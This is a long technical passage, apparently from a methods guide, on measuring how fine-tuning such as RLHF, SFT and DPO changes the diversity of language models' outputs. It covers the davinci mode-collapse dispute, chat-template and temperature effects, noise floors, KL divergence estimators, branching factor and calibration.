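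The RLHF result assumes that training reaches the optimum. In practice, developers stop early, and the algorithms limit the size of each update. A model whose training stops early may be more varied than its target, or less varied if the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe dominates. Hubinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding an explicit KL penalty made little difference to true quality compared with stopping training at the same KL. $\beta$ alone is therefore a poor guide to how a finished model will behave.

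Both optima are also defined separately for each prompt, as if the model could adjust each distribution independently. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it to give one answer to arithmetic questions may also make its poems more alike. Neither objective specifies what should happen on prompts outside the training set.

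## Choosing the reference, the prompts and the sampling settings

Two output distributions can differ for many reasons besides the training method. The models may have started from different weights, or one may have received a chat-formatted prompt and a lower temperature. To isolate the effect of the method, the researcher has to keep everything else equal or vary the other conditions one at a time. The researcher first has to decide what to compare the model with.

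### Five references

| Reference | Question it answers | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Previous checkpoint | What did this stage of training change? | Both sets of weights, or many samples from each model |
| Human-written text | Do the model's texts vary as much as people's do, and in the same ways? | Several human texts per prompt, preferably from before chatbots were common |
| Human answers | Does the model give each answer as often as a population does? | A survey or experiment with the same wording and options |
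| Human preferences | Does each kind of response appear as often as people prefer it? | Several people's judgements of the same responses, kept separate |
| A stated target | How far is the model from what its developer wants? | A written distribution, such as equal probability for every number from 1 to 100 |

We can attribute a change to training only if the comparison includes an earlier checkpoint. But the earlier model is not a standard of quality, because some of the variety in its outputs consists of mistakes. Measuring both checkpoints against one of the other references shows how large the change was and whether it was an improvement.

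The same outputs can match one reference and not another. People do not choose random numbers evenly, so a model that matches human answers will not match a uniform distribution. Similarly, if a model gives a claim an 80 per cent probability and answers in proportion, it will answer "no" one time in five, but many users would rather hear "probably" every time. A measure of variety would count that consistent answer as collapse, although the developer may have wanted it.

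In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues that the value of variation depends on the task. Variation is usually an error in factual answers and a benefit in brainstorming. A single response can also need consistency in one part and variation in another. For example, a model asked how to manage severe chronic pain should give the same safe dosages every time but offer a range of treatments. A single diversity score for the whole response would combine variation in dosages with variation in treatments, so the reference may have to apply to only part of the response.

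### The davinci dispute

An early argument about mode collapse made several mistakes that a careful design prevents. In November 2022 the pseudonymous researcher Janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, originally under a title that gave RLHF as the cause. Janus had asked two of OpenAI's GPT-3 models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The fine-tuned model text-davinci-002 put far more probability on 97 than on any other number. With other wordings of the prompt, its most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, at probabilities from about 10 to 70 per cent.

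Eleven days later Janus published a correction saying that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. It had used a form of SFT, fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations and on model-written samples that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected. The observations were sound, but the explanation assumed a training method that no one had checked against OpenAI's documentation.

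The correction did not completely rule out RLHF as a cause. In the comments on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a reader reported that Jan Leike of OpenAI had said the highly rated samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models were trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have learned its narrow range of outputs from their samples.

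Conjecture published a reply in March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. It found that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, did not settle on 97 when given the original prompt. Across four prompts, the base model's next-token entropy was not consistently higher than that of the fine-tuned models. Conjecture also argued that RLHF's KL penalty keeps a model's entropy close to that of its starting model. But a small KL divergence does not guarantee variety, as the best-of-16 example in the previous section showed.

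Commenters pointed out that the reply had compared the fine-tuned models with the wrong base model, davinci. OpenAI had built both fine-tuned models on a later model, code-davinci-002. With the right baseline, the author at first reported no case in which the base model had by far the lowest entropy. The revised post does include a prompt on which the base model's entropy is lowest, but text-davinci-002 apparently did not answer that prompt with a number from 0 to 100. A researcher who can keep trying prompts will probably find one to support either side, so it is better to fix the set of prompts before looking at results.

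Janus had found that text-davinci-002 kept ending one story with the narrator walking out. A reply got the same ending from davinci in six of ten completions, but at a temperature of 0.3, so the test does not show how often davinci would end the story that way at a temperature of 1.

Another objection concerned the metric. Janus had passed on an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model trained for too long on a reward for positive sentiment. Its stories ended at a wedding party whatever the prompt. A commenter noted that such a model could still have many plausible next words at every step, so its next-token entropy might look normal, and suggested comparing whole texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The author had already tried this and given up because the embedding model put similar completions far apart. Trying a metric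 on a few pairs of texts that are obviously alike, and a few that are not, would reveal this kind of failure early.

Some users found the narrowing too obvious to doubt. The same commenter had spent a few hours asking for Japanese waka verse and got no usable poem from text-davinci-003, whereas text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and forms. This is weak evidence about RLHF, since one person chose the task and judged the results. Other complaints were about ChatGPT, where longer prompts and the system prompt may have contributed to the narrowing. But the complaints did reveal a gap in the reply, because a handful of requests for random numbers is not much evidence about poetry.

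Nobody can rerun the tests to settle the matter. OpenAI shut off that generation of models in January 2024, according to a user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How to request the older models davinci-002 and babbage-002?*. Even while the models were available, OpenAI's interface did not give probabilities for all tokens, so the reply could give only a range for some of the entropies. Models with published weights avoid both problems.

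### Matched checkpoints

The cleanest way to compare fine-tuning methods is to train several copies of one checkpoint, each with a different method. The copies should train on the same prompts and, as far as possible, the same responses. For example, one copy could train by SFT on the preferred response in each pair while another trains by DPO on both responses. If the SFT copy trained on human-written responses and the DPO copy on its own samples, differences between them could come from the data as well as the method. A model that has had less training will usually have changed less, so researchers can save checkpoints during training and compare the copies at equal quality or at equal KL divergence from the original checkpoint.

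Training every copy takes a lot of compute, so many studies use model families whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage. The difference between consecutive checkpoints is the effect of one stage, given the stages before it. For example, DPO might remove much less variety from a model that SFT has already made repetitive than from one whose outputs are still varied.

Models in a published family may also differ in more than the factor being studied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares two versions of the open model Olmo 3 that went through the same sequence of methods with different data. But the second version's SFT stage began from the first version's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model, so the two versions differ in their starting point as well as their data.

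### Chat template or plain prompt

Assistants normally receive prompts in a chat template, which adds special markers where the system's, user's and assistant's text begins. Base models have seen little or no text in this format. If the base model gets a plain prompt and the assistant gets the same prompt in a template, the comparison measures the combined effect of training and format.

The chat template alone can have a large effect on the diversity of a model's responses. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) gave five fine-tuned models the same instructions with and without the template, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Across nine tasks, diversity was lower with the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one story-completion task, the average distance between the meanings of Llama 3 8B Instruct's responses was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Replacing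 the template's special markers with meaningless ones, or with plain-text labels for the user and the assistant, still reduced diversity compared with the bare instruction, so the effect does not depend only on the special markers.

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) illustrates the same effect with a request for a metaphor about time. With templates, fourteen models mostly compared time to a river or a weaver. Without templates, they also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

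One remedy is to drop the template for every model. *LLM DNA* (2025), which uses models' responses to work out which models are related, recommends this as the fairer comparison between chat and base models. Its accuracy rose by 1 to 3 per cent without the templates. But most people use an assistant through its template, so the plain-prompt result does not describe the variety they get. Without its template, an assistant may also stop doing the task properly, which could account for some of the extra variety.

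Measuring the fine-tuned model both with and without its chat template is safer. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compared five pairs of base and fine-tuned models on story writing under three conditions: the base model with a completion prompt, the fine-tuned model with the same prompt, and the fine-tuned model with its chat template. The first two conditions differ only in training, and the last two only in format. Diversity fell significantly in both comparisons for almost every model and measure, so the template accounts for only part of the gap.

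Base models often respond to a story prompt with repetitive text or something that is not a story. Peeperkorn and colleagues therefore began every response with the first 20 tokens of a human story. Each of their 53 prompts had 50 human stories, which gave 50 different openings per prompt. The openings add some human variety to every model's output, so the absolute scores are probably too high, but every model received the same openings.

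### Equal or recommended temperatures

Developers often recommend different sampling settings for a base model and for the assistant built on it. Using the same settings for both isolates the effect of training, while using the recommended settings shows what users get. The choice can change the result considerably. Suppose a base model gives three one-token answers with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at a temperature of 1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 95, 4 and 1 per cent. The table shows the collision ratio with the base model as the reference.

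| Base model's temperature | Fine-tuned model's temperature | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.15 |

The weights are the same in every row. A low shared temperature makes the loss of variety look smaller here because it removes variety from the base model's outputs, while the fine-tuned model's outputs already have little. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for all their models, although the recommended setting for the base model was 1.0. This treats the models equally, but it may understate how much variety training removed.

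A temperature of 1 with no top-p or top-k filter is the natural setting for tests of the theory in the previous section, because its formulas describe the unmodified probabilities. Measuring at several temperatures is better still, because if raising the fine-tuned model's temperature restores the reference distribution, training did little more than sharpen it. Janus found no such recovery in text-davinci-002. Its answers were almost as repetitive at a temperature of 1.4 as before, and at 1.9 they became nonsense. The sweep also needs a quality check, since nonsense scores well on most measures of variety.

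### Length, reasoning and overlap

Fine-tuning often changes response length, and many measures of variety depend on length. If words are picked at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, a 100-word text will contain about 95 different words, or 95 per cent of its total, while a 1,000-word text will contain about 632, or 63 per cent. The longer text looks much more repetitive, although the same process produced both.

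Researchers can control for this by correcting the metric for the number of repeats expected by chance, comparing only responses of similar length, or cutting every response at the same point. Peeperkorn and colleagues set a limit of 500 tokens per story. A limit makes the comparison more even, but it discards the endings, and the davinci dispute suggests that stories may be most alike there. Comparisons with human writing also need texts of similar length.

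Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer, and users may never see it, so the researcher has to decide whether to count it as part of the response. Karouzos and colleagues deleted the reasoning before measuring variety, so their scores describe only the answers. A researcher who uses token probabilities instead of sampled answers still has to sample new reasoning for every answer, because the probabilities depend on the reasoning that came before. Suppose a model reaches A in half its runs and B in the other half, and by the end of each run gives that answer a probability close to 1. The entropy of the answer token after any one chain of reasoning is then close to zero, even though the answers are split evenly across runs.

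In a separate experiment, Karouzos and colleagues also turned the reasoning off and concluded that doing so does not restore variety. That holds for most of their tasks, but in their per-task scores for the final reasoning model, variety roughly doubled on all three summarisation tasks while the quality of the summaries fell.

Test prompts may also have appeared in the training data. A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers will repeat them, and this looks like a general loss of variety. Overlap can also distort the result in the other direction. Peeperkorn and colleagues point out that their human stories could easily have been in the base models' training data, which would make those models look more human. A common check is to search the training data for long word sequences from the test. Karouzos and colleagues looked for matching runs of 13 tokens and found an overlap of at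 most 2 per cent for nine datasets and 7 to 30 per cent for six others. The patterns were similar in both groups. They searched only the post-training data, so they cannot rule out overlap with the base model's much larger training set.

### One prompt or many

Results from a single prompt show only how the model responds to one wording. If text-davinci-002 answers 97 most often with one wording and 33 most often with another, a report based on either prompt alone would misidentify its most common answer. Pooling the answers from both prompts before measuring variety would make the model appear more varied than it is on either one. It is better to calculate the metric for each prompt separately and then average the results. Similarity between responses to different prompts needs its own measure.

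The prompts should also cover the uses that the conclusion is about. Yun and colleagues drew 512 prompts from each of six datasets and generated 10 responses to each prompt, a design that supports claims about a type of task. For three more open-ended tasks, such as writing a news item, they generated 1,024 responses to one prompt, which gives a detailed picture of one distribution.

### The noise floor

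Even a perfect model would not exactly match a sample of human answers, because two samples of people also differ. The distance between two such samples is the noise floor. To estimate it, a researcher splits the human respondents at random into two halves, calculates the distance between the two halves' answers, and averages the result over many splits. A perfect model would score about this average with the same number of answers.

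Suppose 200 people answer a question and the population is split 60/30/10. Two random halves of 100 people will differ by a total variation distance of about 0.07 on average. A model at a distance of 0.35 is clearly different from the population, but the difference between 0.08 and 0.09 is too small to rank two models. The noise floor, which is the distance expected from chance alone, should be estimated with the same sample sizes as the model comparison. If the researcher compares all 200 people with the model's exact probabilities, chance alone produces a distance of only about 0.035, so a floor estimated from the two halves would be twice as high as it should be.

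The noise floor exists because total variation adds up absolute differences. Random errors in the shares do not cancel out, so they push the estimate upwards when the true distance is small. The table shows the average distance between two samples from the same distribution.

| Answers in each sample | Three options, 60/30/10 | 100 equally likely numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
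| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

If two perfect random-number generators each gave 100 answers to a hundred-option question, sampling noise alone would make their distributions appear to differ in about half of their probability. This bias grows with the number of options, so a researcher needs the noise floor for each question to compare distances on a yes/no question with distances on a hundred-option one. The bias shrinks with more samples, so the model with more samples can look better for that reason alone.

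Small samples also cause problems for other measures. If a model answers "never" 1 per cent of the time, more than a third of samples of 100 will not contain that answer. The estimated forward KL is then infinite if any people chose "never", although the true value may be modest. Adding a small count to every option keeps the estimate finite, but the result depends on the size of the count. Estimating the collision probability by squaring the observed shares counts every answer as a match with itself. With ten answers on each side, this lowers the collision ratio in the 60/30/10 example from 1.97 to about 1.78. Counting matches only between different answers removes the bias from both collision probabilities.

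The same method works for human-written text. With 50 human stories per prompt, a researcher can compare one half with the other and then compare 25 model stories with 25 human ones. Some measures need far more text. Peeperkorn and colleagues pooled all 53 prompts to calculate their measures of overlap with human writing, because 50 stories are too few for a reliable value.

In *A Statistical Approach to Quantifying LLM Human Alignment*, Hong, Liu and Caldas developed a test of whether a model represents a group of people well enough to stand in for them. Using Pew Research Center surveys, they found GPT-3.5-Turbo largely misaligned with every group they tested. With enough respondents, though, a standard significance test for any difference will detect a gap too small to matter, so readers need the distance and the noise floor to judge whether a gap is large.

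### Uncertainty across prompts

A study with 53 prompts and 50 responses to each has 2,650 responses, but they are not 2,650 independent pieces of evidence about the training method. Responses to the same prompt share whatever is unusual about that prompt. For a simple average over $N$ prompts with $K$ responses each, the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{response}}^2}{NK}}$$

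where $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is how much prompts differ from one another and $\sigma_{\text{response}}$ is how much responses to one prompt differ. If these are 0.1 and 0.2, the standard error is 0.0143. Doubling the number of responses per prompt reduces it only to 0.0140, while doubling the number of prompts reduces it to 0.0101.

Resampling the prompts (a bootstrap) gives a confidence interval without assuming a formula. The researcher calculates the change in the metric between the two models on each prompt, then draws $N$ prompts at random from the $N$ available, allowing repeats, and averages their changes. After several thousand such draws, the middle 95 per cent of the averages forms the interval. Using per-prompt changes removes the differences between easy and hard prompts that affect both models equally. If the prompts come from only a few datasets and the claim is about tasks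 in general, the researcher should resample whole datasets first.

Resampling individual responses with replacement is risky when measuring variety, because it puts exact copies into each new sample and makes the model appear less varied than it is.

Peeperkorn and colleagues also compared their models prompt by prompt, using one-tailed paired t-tests that could detect a loss of diversity but not a gain. One-tailed tests are reasonable when earlier work strongly suggests the direction of the change, but a two-sided interval is safer here because fine-tuning can also make a model's outputs too varied.

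None of these intervals accounts for differences between training runs. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, most runs settled on 1, but a different random seed could lead to 2. Testing on thousands of prompts can establish how one finished model differs from another, but a claim about RLHF or SFT in general also needs several training runs, and preferably several base models.

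### Checklist

- Name the reference and explain why the model should resemble it on this task.
- Confirm from the developer's documentation which base model, methods and data produced each checkpoint.
- Compare checkpoints that differ in one training stage, and measure the variety of the training examples too.
- Choose the prompts before looking at results, from the tasks that the conclusion will cover.
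- Run the fine-tuned model with its chat template and with the base model's prompt.
- Report the temperature, top-p, top-k and length limit, and repeat the main result at more than one temperature.
- Check whether length explains the difference, and whether the extra variety is only lower quality.
- For reasoning models, state which part of the output the metric covers and sample new reasoning for every answer.
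- Search the training data for the test prompts and their answers.
- Test the metric on texts that are obviously alike and obviously different.
- Give the noise floor for the same sample size next to every distance.
- Calculate intervals by resampling prompts, and repeat the training before making claims about a method.

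## Measuring the change from the model's own probabilities

With the weights of a model from before and after fine-tuning, a researcher can compare the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same response, as well as comparing samples. The response can be any text, including text that one of them generated. The ratio of the two probabilities shows how much more or less likely training has made that response, and KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio. Next-token entropy and calibration also come from the models' probabilities, and they show kinds of change that KL divergence doesn't show.

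### Why the exact KL is out of reach

If every answer is a single token, computing the exact KL takes one pass through each network, because one pass gives the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. For longer responses with no maximum length, the exact KL is a sum over infinitely many possible strings. Amini and colleagues note that efficient algorithms exist for some very simple models, such as deterministic finite-state automata, where the next symbol depends only on the current state and the number of states is fixed. In a neural language model, the next token can depend on every earlier one, so no similarly efficient algorithm is known.

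But KL is an average, so sampling can estimate it. Suppose the starting model $\pi_0$ answers "often", "sometimes" and "never" 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and the tuned model $\pi$ answers 95, 4 and 1 per cent. The true value of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ is 0.333 nats, and we can check each estimator against it. All the estimators below use responses sampled from the tuned model. Measuring the opposite direction would require sampling from the starting model instead.

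### Plain and non-negative estimates

The plain Monte Carlo estimator samples a response, takes the log ratio of its two probabilities, and averages over many samples:

$$k_1(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

A sample of "often" gives $\log(0.95/0.60) = 0.46$. The other two answers give −2.01 and −2.30, although a KL divergence cannot be negative. The average over many samples is still correct because the negative values are rare.

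Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described two alternatives that never go below zero. One is half the square of the log ratio, which varies less but has the wrong average. The other starts from the inverse ratio $r = \pi_0(y)/\pi(y)$ and adds $r - 1$ to the plain estimate:

$$k_3(y) = r - 1 - \log r$$

Adding $r - 1$ to $-\log r$ leaves the average unchanged because $r$ averages 1 over samples from $\pi$. Each response contributes $\pi(y) \times \pi_0(y)/\pi(y) = \pi_0(y)$ to the average of $r$, and these probabilities sum to 1. The result cannot be negative because $\log r$ never exceeds $r - 1$.

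| Sampled answer | Chance of drawing it | Plain | Half squared | Schulman's $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often | 95% | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Sometimes | 4% | −2.01 | 2.03 | 4.49 |
| Never | 1% | −2.30 | 2.65 | 6.70 |
| Average | | 0.333 | 0.208 | 0.333 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.07 |

Schulman's estimator has about twice the standard deviation of the plain one here, so it needs almost four times as many samples for the same precision. Small batches are also misleading, because 60% of ten-sample batches will contain only "often". The plain estimate from such a batch is 0.46, which is too high. Schulman's is 0.09, which is far too low even though its values don't vary within the batch.

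When the two models are close, the comparison reverses and Schulman's estimator, $k_3$, is the less noisy one. If training had moved the answers only to 62/29/9, the true KL would be 0.0010 nats. The plain estimator would have a standard deviation of 0.045, more than forty times the KL itself, while Schulman's would have a standard deviation of 0.0015. $k_3$ is therefore a good choice early in reinforcement learning, when the model has changed very little, but a poor one for comparing a base model with a finished assistant.

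Both formulas require samples from the distribution in the numerator. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, the result is still non-negative but estimates neither direction of KL. Top-p sampling can break this requirement without the researcher noticing. With a top-p of 0.9, the tuned model always answers "often", and its true KL from the unfiltered starting model is 0.51 nats. Schulman's estimator gives 0.11 however many samples the researcher draws, because $r$ no longer averages 1. The plain estimator gives the correct 0.51 if the researcher uses the filtered probability of 1 for "often", but 0.46 with the unfiltered probability of 0.95.

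### Summing exact next-token divergences

Sampling a whole response and keeping only the probability of each chosen token throws information away, since both networks have already computed probabilities for all the other tokens. Amini and colleagues use them. Their estimator samples a response as before, but at each position it computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions and then adds up the results:

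$$\hat{K}_{\text{RB}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y^{(m)}_{<t})\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of sampled responses. This technique, called Rao–Blackwellisation, replaces a random draw with an exact average wherever that average can be calculated. The resulting estimator has the same mean as the plain estimator, is never negative, and never has a larger variance.

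For the one-token answers above, every sample gives exactly 0.333. Suppose instead that "often" is followed by one of two endings, which have equal probability under the starting model and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under the tuned model. After the other two answers, the models' probabilities are the same. The exact divergence at the second step is 0.193 nats after "often" and zero otherwise, so a sample gives either $0.333 + 0.193 = 0.526$ or 0.333. The true total is 0.516. The standard deviation is 0.04, compared with 0.80 for the plain estimator, and the remaining variation comes only from whether the sample begins with "often".

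Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They started with a version that had already learned to write film reviews and used DPO to make its reviews positive. They then generated 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts, which were the first two to eight words or word pieces of a review. The results with one sample per prompt were as follows.

| Estimator | Estimated KL (nats) | Standard deviation |
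|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 6.76 | 0.11 |
| Schulman's $k_3$ | 6.28 | 2.54 |

The standard deviations are for the average over all 512 prompts. A plain estimate of 6.76 ± 0.16 therefore implies a spread of about 3.6 nats for one sample on one prompt, so a KL estimate from a handful of responses is nearly useless. Rao–Blackwellisation roughly halves the variance, as doubling the number of plain samples would. This is a modest benefit when measuring a finished model over hundreds of prompts, where it is usually practical to draw the extra samples, and a larger one when measuring a single prompt.

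Schulman's estimator does badly because the tuned model still occasionally writes a negative review. If the starting model was 1,000 times as likely to write that review, the plain estimate for the sample is −6.9 and Schulman's is 992. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability in calculating the ratio, but missing a few very rare samples would produce the same shortfall. They also tried multiplying $r - 1$ by the coefficient that minimises the variance, instead of by 1. In the three-answer example, this coefficient is 0.34 and cuts the standard deviation to 0.05, but on the film reviews it gave no improvement over the plain estimator.

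### The same estimators inside training

Reinforcement learning uses the slope of the KL penalty as well as its value, because training depends on how each parameter affects the penalty. An estimator with the right average can still give the wrong slope. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares subtracting the estimate from the reward, where it is treated as a fixed number, with adding it to the loss and differentiating it directly.

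Consider the plain estimator in the loss. Differentiating $\log \pi(y)$ and averaging over the model's own samples gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

On average, the penalty does not push the model in any direction, whatever $\beta$ is, and only adds noise. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each combination, at several values of $\beta$.

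| Estimator | Added to | Average slope | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Reward | correct | stable |
| Plain | Loss | zero | unstable in some runs |
| Schulman's $k_3$ | Reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| Schulman's $k_3$ | Loss | wrong | stable |

The last row describes the version in GRPO. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient is that of a forward KL at each token, so it still limits how far the model moves, but through a different penalty from the intended one. Putting the plain estimator in the reward produced better models. At $\beta = 0.05$, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college science questions outside the training task. For Llama, the advantage was 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on science.

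Two published models trained with the same $\beta$ may have had different penalties, or in one case effectively none. The formula for the RLHF optimum assumes the reverse KL, so a test of that formula has to use a training run whose code penalises the reverse KL. Noise in the KL estimate also matters. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the plain estimator and 18 with their Rao–Blackwellised estimator, varying $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76 per cent came from the Rao–Blackwellised runs.

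### Per response or per token

A KL of 6.76 nats seems large for a twenty-token reply and small for a two-page essay. Dividing by length helps account for this, and there are two ways to do it. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and contributes 2 nats, and another has 100 tokens and contributes 5. Dividing total nats by total tokens gives 0.064 nats per token, while averaging the two responses' per-token rates gives 0.125. Papers do not always specify which method they use.

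Per-token figures also fall with length when training has mainly changed how responses begin. If the first ten tokens together contribute 5 nats and each later token contributes 0.01, the average is 0.108 nats per token for a 50-token response and 0.020 for a 500-token response, even though the divergence at each shared position is the same. Plotting the divergence at each position avoids this problem, and the Rao–Blackwellised estimator already computes the values needed.

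Some researchers compute the next-token divergence along a fixed text, such as a human-written article, to compare all the models on the same contexts. This comparison is valid, but summing the divergences over the text does not give the KL divergence between the models' responses, because neither model generated the text.

### Different tokenisers and hidden probabilities

A model and its fine-tuned version normally share a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Models from different families do not, so their next-token distributions cover different sets of tokens. If the next word in a text is one of eight equally likely words, a model whose tokeniser keeps words whole has eight choices at one step, while a model whose tokeniser cuts each word into three pieces may have two choices at each of three steps. Both models have the same distribution over text, but the first appears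 to have four times as many options per token.

Whole-text probabilities are easier to compare because the token probabilities multiply to give the probability of the text, and dividing the log-probability by the number of characters instead of tokens puts both models on one scale. A small error remains because a model can usually produce the same text with more than one sequence of tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, avoid the difficulty by calculating a ratio between each assistant and its own base model, then comparing these ratios between families. They say that even these ratios show patterns, not precise differences.

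Closed models are even harder to measure. The plain estimator needs only the probability of each sampled token under both models, which an interface can provide if it scores supplied text. Entropy and the Rao–Blackwellised estimator need the full distribution. Suppose an interface lists only the few most likely tokens, which together have a probability of 90 per cent, and the vocabulary has about 50,000 more. The unlisted tokens could add as little as 0.23 nats to the entropy or as much as 1.31, depending on how evenly the remaining 10 per cent is spread among them. If the interface gives no probabilities, the researcher has to count sampled answers, which works for short lists of options but not for essays.

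### Opposite changes with the same KL

Fine-tuning could change a model's probabilities for three answers from 60/30/10 percent to 95/4/1 or to 26/38/36. The KL divergence from the starting model is 0.33 nats in both cases, but entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.22 nats in the first and rises to 1.09 in the second. KL measures how far the distribution moved, but not whether it became more concentrated or more spread out.

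The KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original also doesn't distinguish style from substance. If a model learns to open every reply with a phrase that it used to choose 1 per cent of the time, that adds 4.6 nats. If it learns to always answer "yes" to a question on which it used to be evenly split, that adds only 0.69 nats, though most users would care more about this change.

A researcher can break up the total KL by position or by prompt, or look at which tokens contribute most. A researcher can also sort responses into categories, such as "agrees" and "disagrees", and calculate the KL between the two models' shares of responses across those categories. This figure cannot exceed the total for whole responses, and the gap is the part of the change that the categories do not capture.

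### Entropy and the branching factor

To find out whether training narrowed the distribution, researchers often average the next-token entropy along sampled responses. Yang and colleagues convert this average into an effective number of choices per step, which they call the branching factor:

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H(Y)}{N}\right)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the whole response and $N$ is its length in tokens. A branching factor of 2 means that the model is as unpredictable as one that picks between two equally likely tokens at every step. For short responses, Yang and colleagues calculate the exact entropy at each position. For long ones, they use the average of $-\log P$ over the sampled tokens. This average needs far less memory and converges to the same value as the exact calculation as the text gets longer.

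Researchers sampled 50 responses per prompt from base and assistant versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, on tasks ranging from exam questions to story writing. The base models' branching factor was typically two to five times the assistants'. The gap was sometimes much wider at the start of a response, at about 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the assistant. The assistants received their prompts in a chat template, so part of the gap may come from the format.

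The branching factor also tended to fall as a response went on, in both base models and assistants. It fell even when the prompt was random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a response with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again. Two models' branching factors are therefore comparable only at equal response lengths. When compared this way, models trained to reason at length still had lower branching factors than ordinary assistants on exam questions.

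Small differences in branching factor add up over a long text. In a separate test on science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, Llama 3 70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its assistant version 1.28. Over 200 tokens, the difference adds up to 4.6 nats, which means the base model has about a hundred times as many effective responses. The two branching factors are nearly equal in this test, which also shows how much the measured gap depends on the task and the temperature.

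One experiment suggests that much of the narrowing occurs early in each response. Yang and colleagues let the base model Llama 3 70B write most of the response, but whenever its top choice had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied a single word. Most of these insertions came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. They conclude that the base model could already produce the narrow continuations, and that post-training steers it towards openings that lead to them. The experiment supports this for the amount of variety, but both models could have low entropy after the same opening and still give different answers.

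Checkpoints from individual stages gave mixed results on which method narrows story writing most. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the SFT stage lowered the branching factor by 42 per cent and DPO by 21 per cent. In the 13-billion version, SFT lowered it by 15 per cent and DPO by 26 per cent. In another openly released set of models, SFT lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, then lowered it to about 2.17. Results from only one of these families would not support a general conclusion about which method narrows outputs.

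The branching factor is an average, so it doesn't show how the choices are spread across a response. Yang and colleagues give the example of two models that produce two-token responses. One has two possible tokens at each step, while the other has four at the first step and only one at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2. Like every other token-level entropy, the branching factor also can't distinguish four wordings of one idea from four different ideas, which is the weakness that commenters found in the entropy tests during the davinci dispute.

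### Calibration after post-training

When questions have correct answers, researchers can also check whether a model's probabilities match its accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 70 per cent are right 70 per cent of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, for which zero is the best possible score. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

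Post-training can make a model more accurate but less calibrated. Suppose a base model splits its probability 60/30/10 among three answers to each question in a set, and the answers are correct at those rates. The model is calibrated, and a sampled answer is right 46 per cent of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2$). Sharpening the split to 95/4/1 raises the accuracy of sampled answers to 58 per cent, but the model now assigns 95 per cent probability to an answer that is right 60 per cent of the time, a calibration error of 0.35. Rewarding correct answers encourages this sharpening.

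OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the usual early evidence that fine-tuning changes a model's probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. Because of the report, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* concedes a case in which RLHF lowered entropy.

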